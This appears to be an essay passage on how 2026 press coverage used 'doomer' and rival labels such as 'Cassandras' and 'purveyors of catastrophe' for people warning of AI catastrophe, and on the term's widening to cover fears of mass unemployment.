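The insult "doomer" seems to have lost some of its force against people who work at the laboratories. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, said the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the summer's incidents made them prominent again. It defined them as people who predict a catastrophic outcome from AI. The Greek translator kept the English word. Bloomberg itself thought AI would probably not kill everyone but that the chances were worryingly high, so it was not using the name to dismiss them.

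The best evidence for the change is that the strongest opponents of regulation, Trump and Sacks, were using other words when the subject mattered most to them. This evidence is imperfect, because Sacks may have said "doomer" on other occasions, Townhall kept using "doomerism", and nobody has published a count. There were so many more articles about extinction that the word may well have appeared more often in September 2026 than ever before, even if reporters applied it less often to any one person.

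Some people called themselves doomers. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) describes how its author went from optimist to doomer. The post is dated 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the publicity around Coxon is unlikely to have persuaded him. One of his reasons was political. He had assumed that a rich society would support people whose jobs AI had taken, but then asked why a state would keep paying people it no longer needed. Workers can now resist a government by withholding their labour, but they would lose that power if machines did all the work. A doomer in Borretti's sense may fear permanent powerlessness as much as death.

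The meaning of "doom" had widened further by November. Townhall asked in the headline of *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) why anyone should "Buy the Doom". Tao Lin of Anthropic had predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and depend on government welfare. The forecast is grim, but it assumes that people survive and have an income. Sacks had already treated warnings about jobs as part of the same exaggeration in 2025.

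Other writers used different terms. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm wrote of "purveyors of catastrophe" and compared them with environmentalists who had predicted ecological collapse, much as critics of AI doomers had borrowed from the climate debate in 2023. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), published around Anthropic's stock-market debut, used "doomsayers" and "Cassandras". In Greek myth, Cassandra made true prophecies that nobody believed, so the name implies that the warnings are correct, although the columnist left that question open.

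None of these displaced "doomer". They are names for people who make predictions, and most writers used them once, for colour. For some people, though, reporters replaced "doomer" with an ordinary description such as "researcher" or "chief executive", which shows where the person worked but not what they believe. They could do this because readers recognised the employers of Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei. Borretti had no such title, and neither do most people who post about AI on forums, so "doomer" remains the easiest word to use for them.
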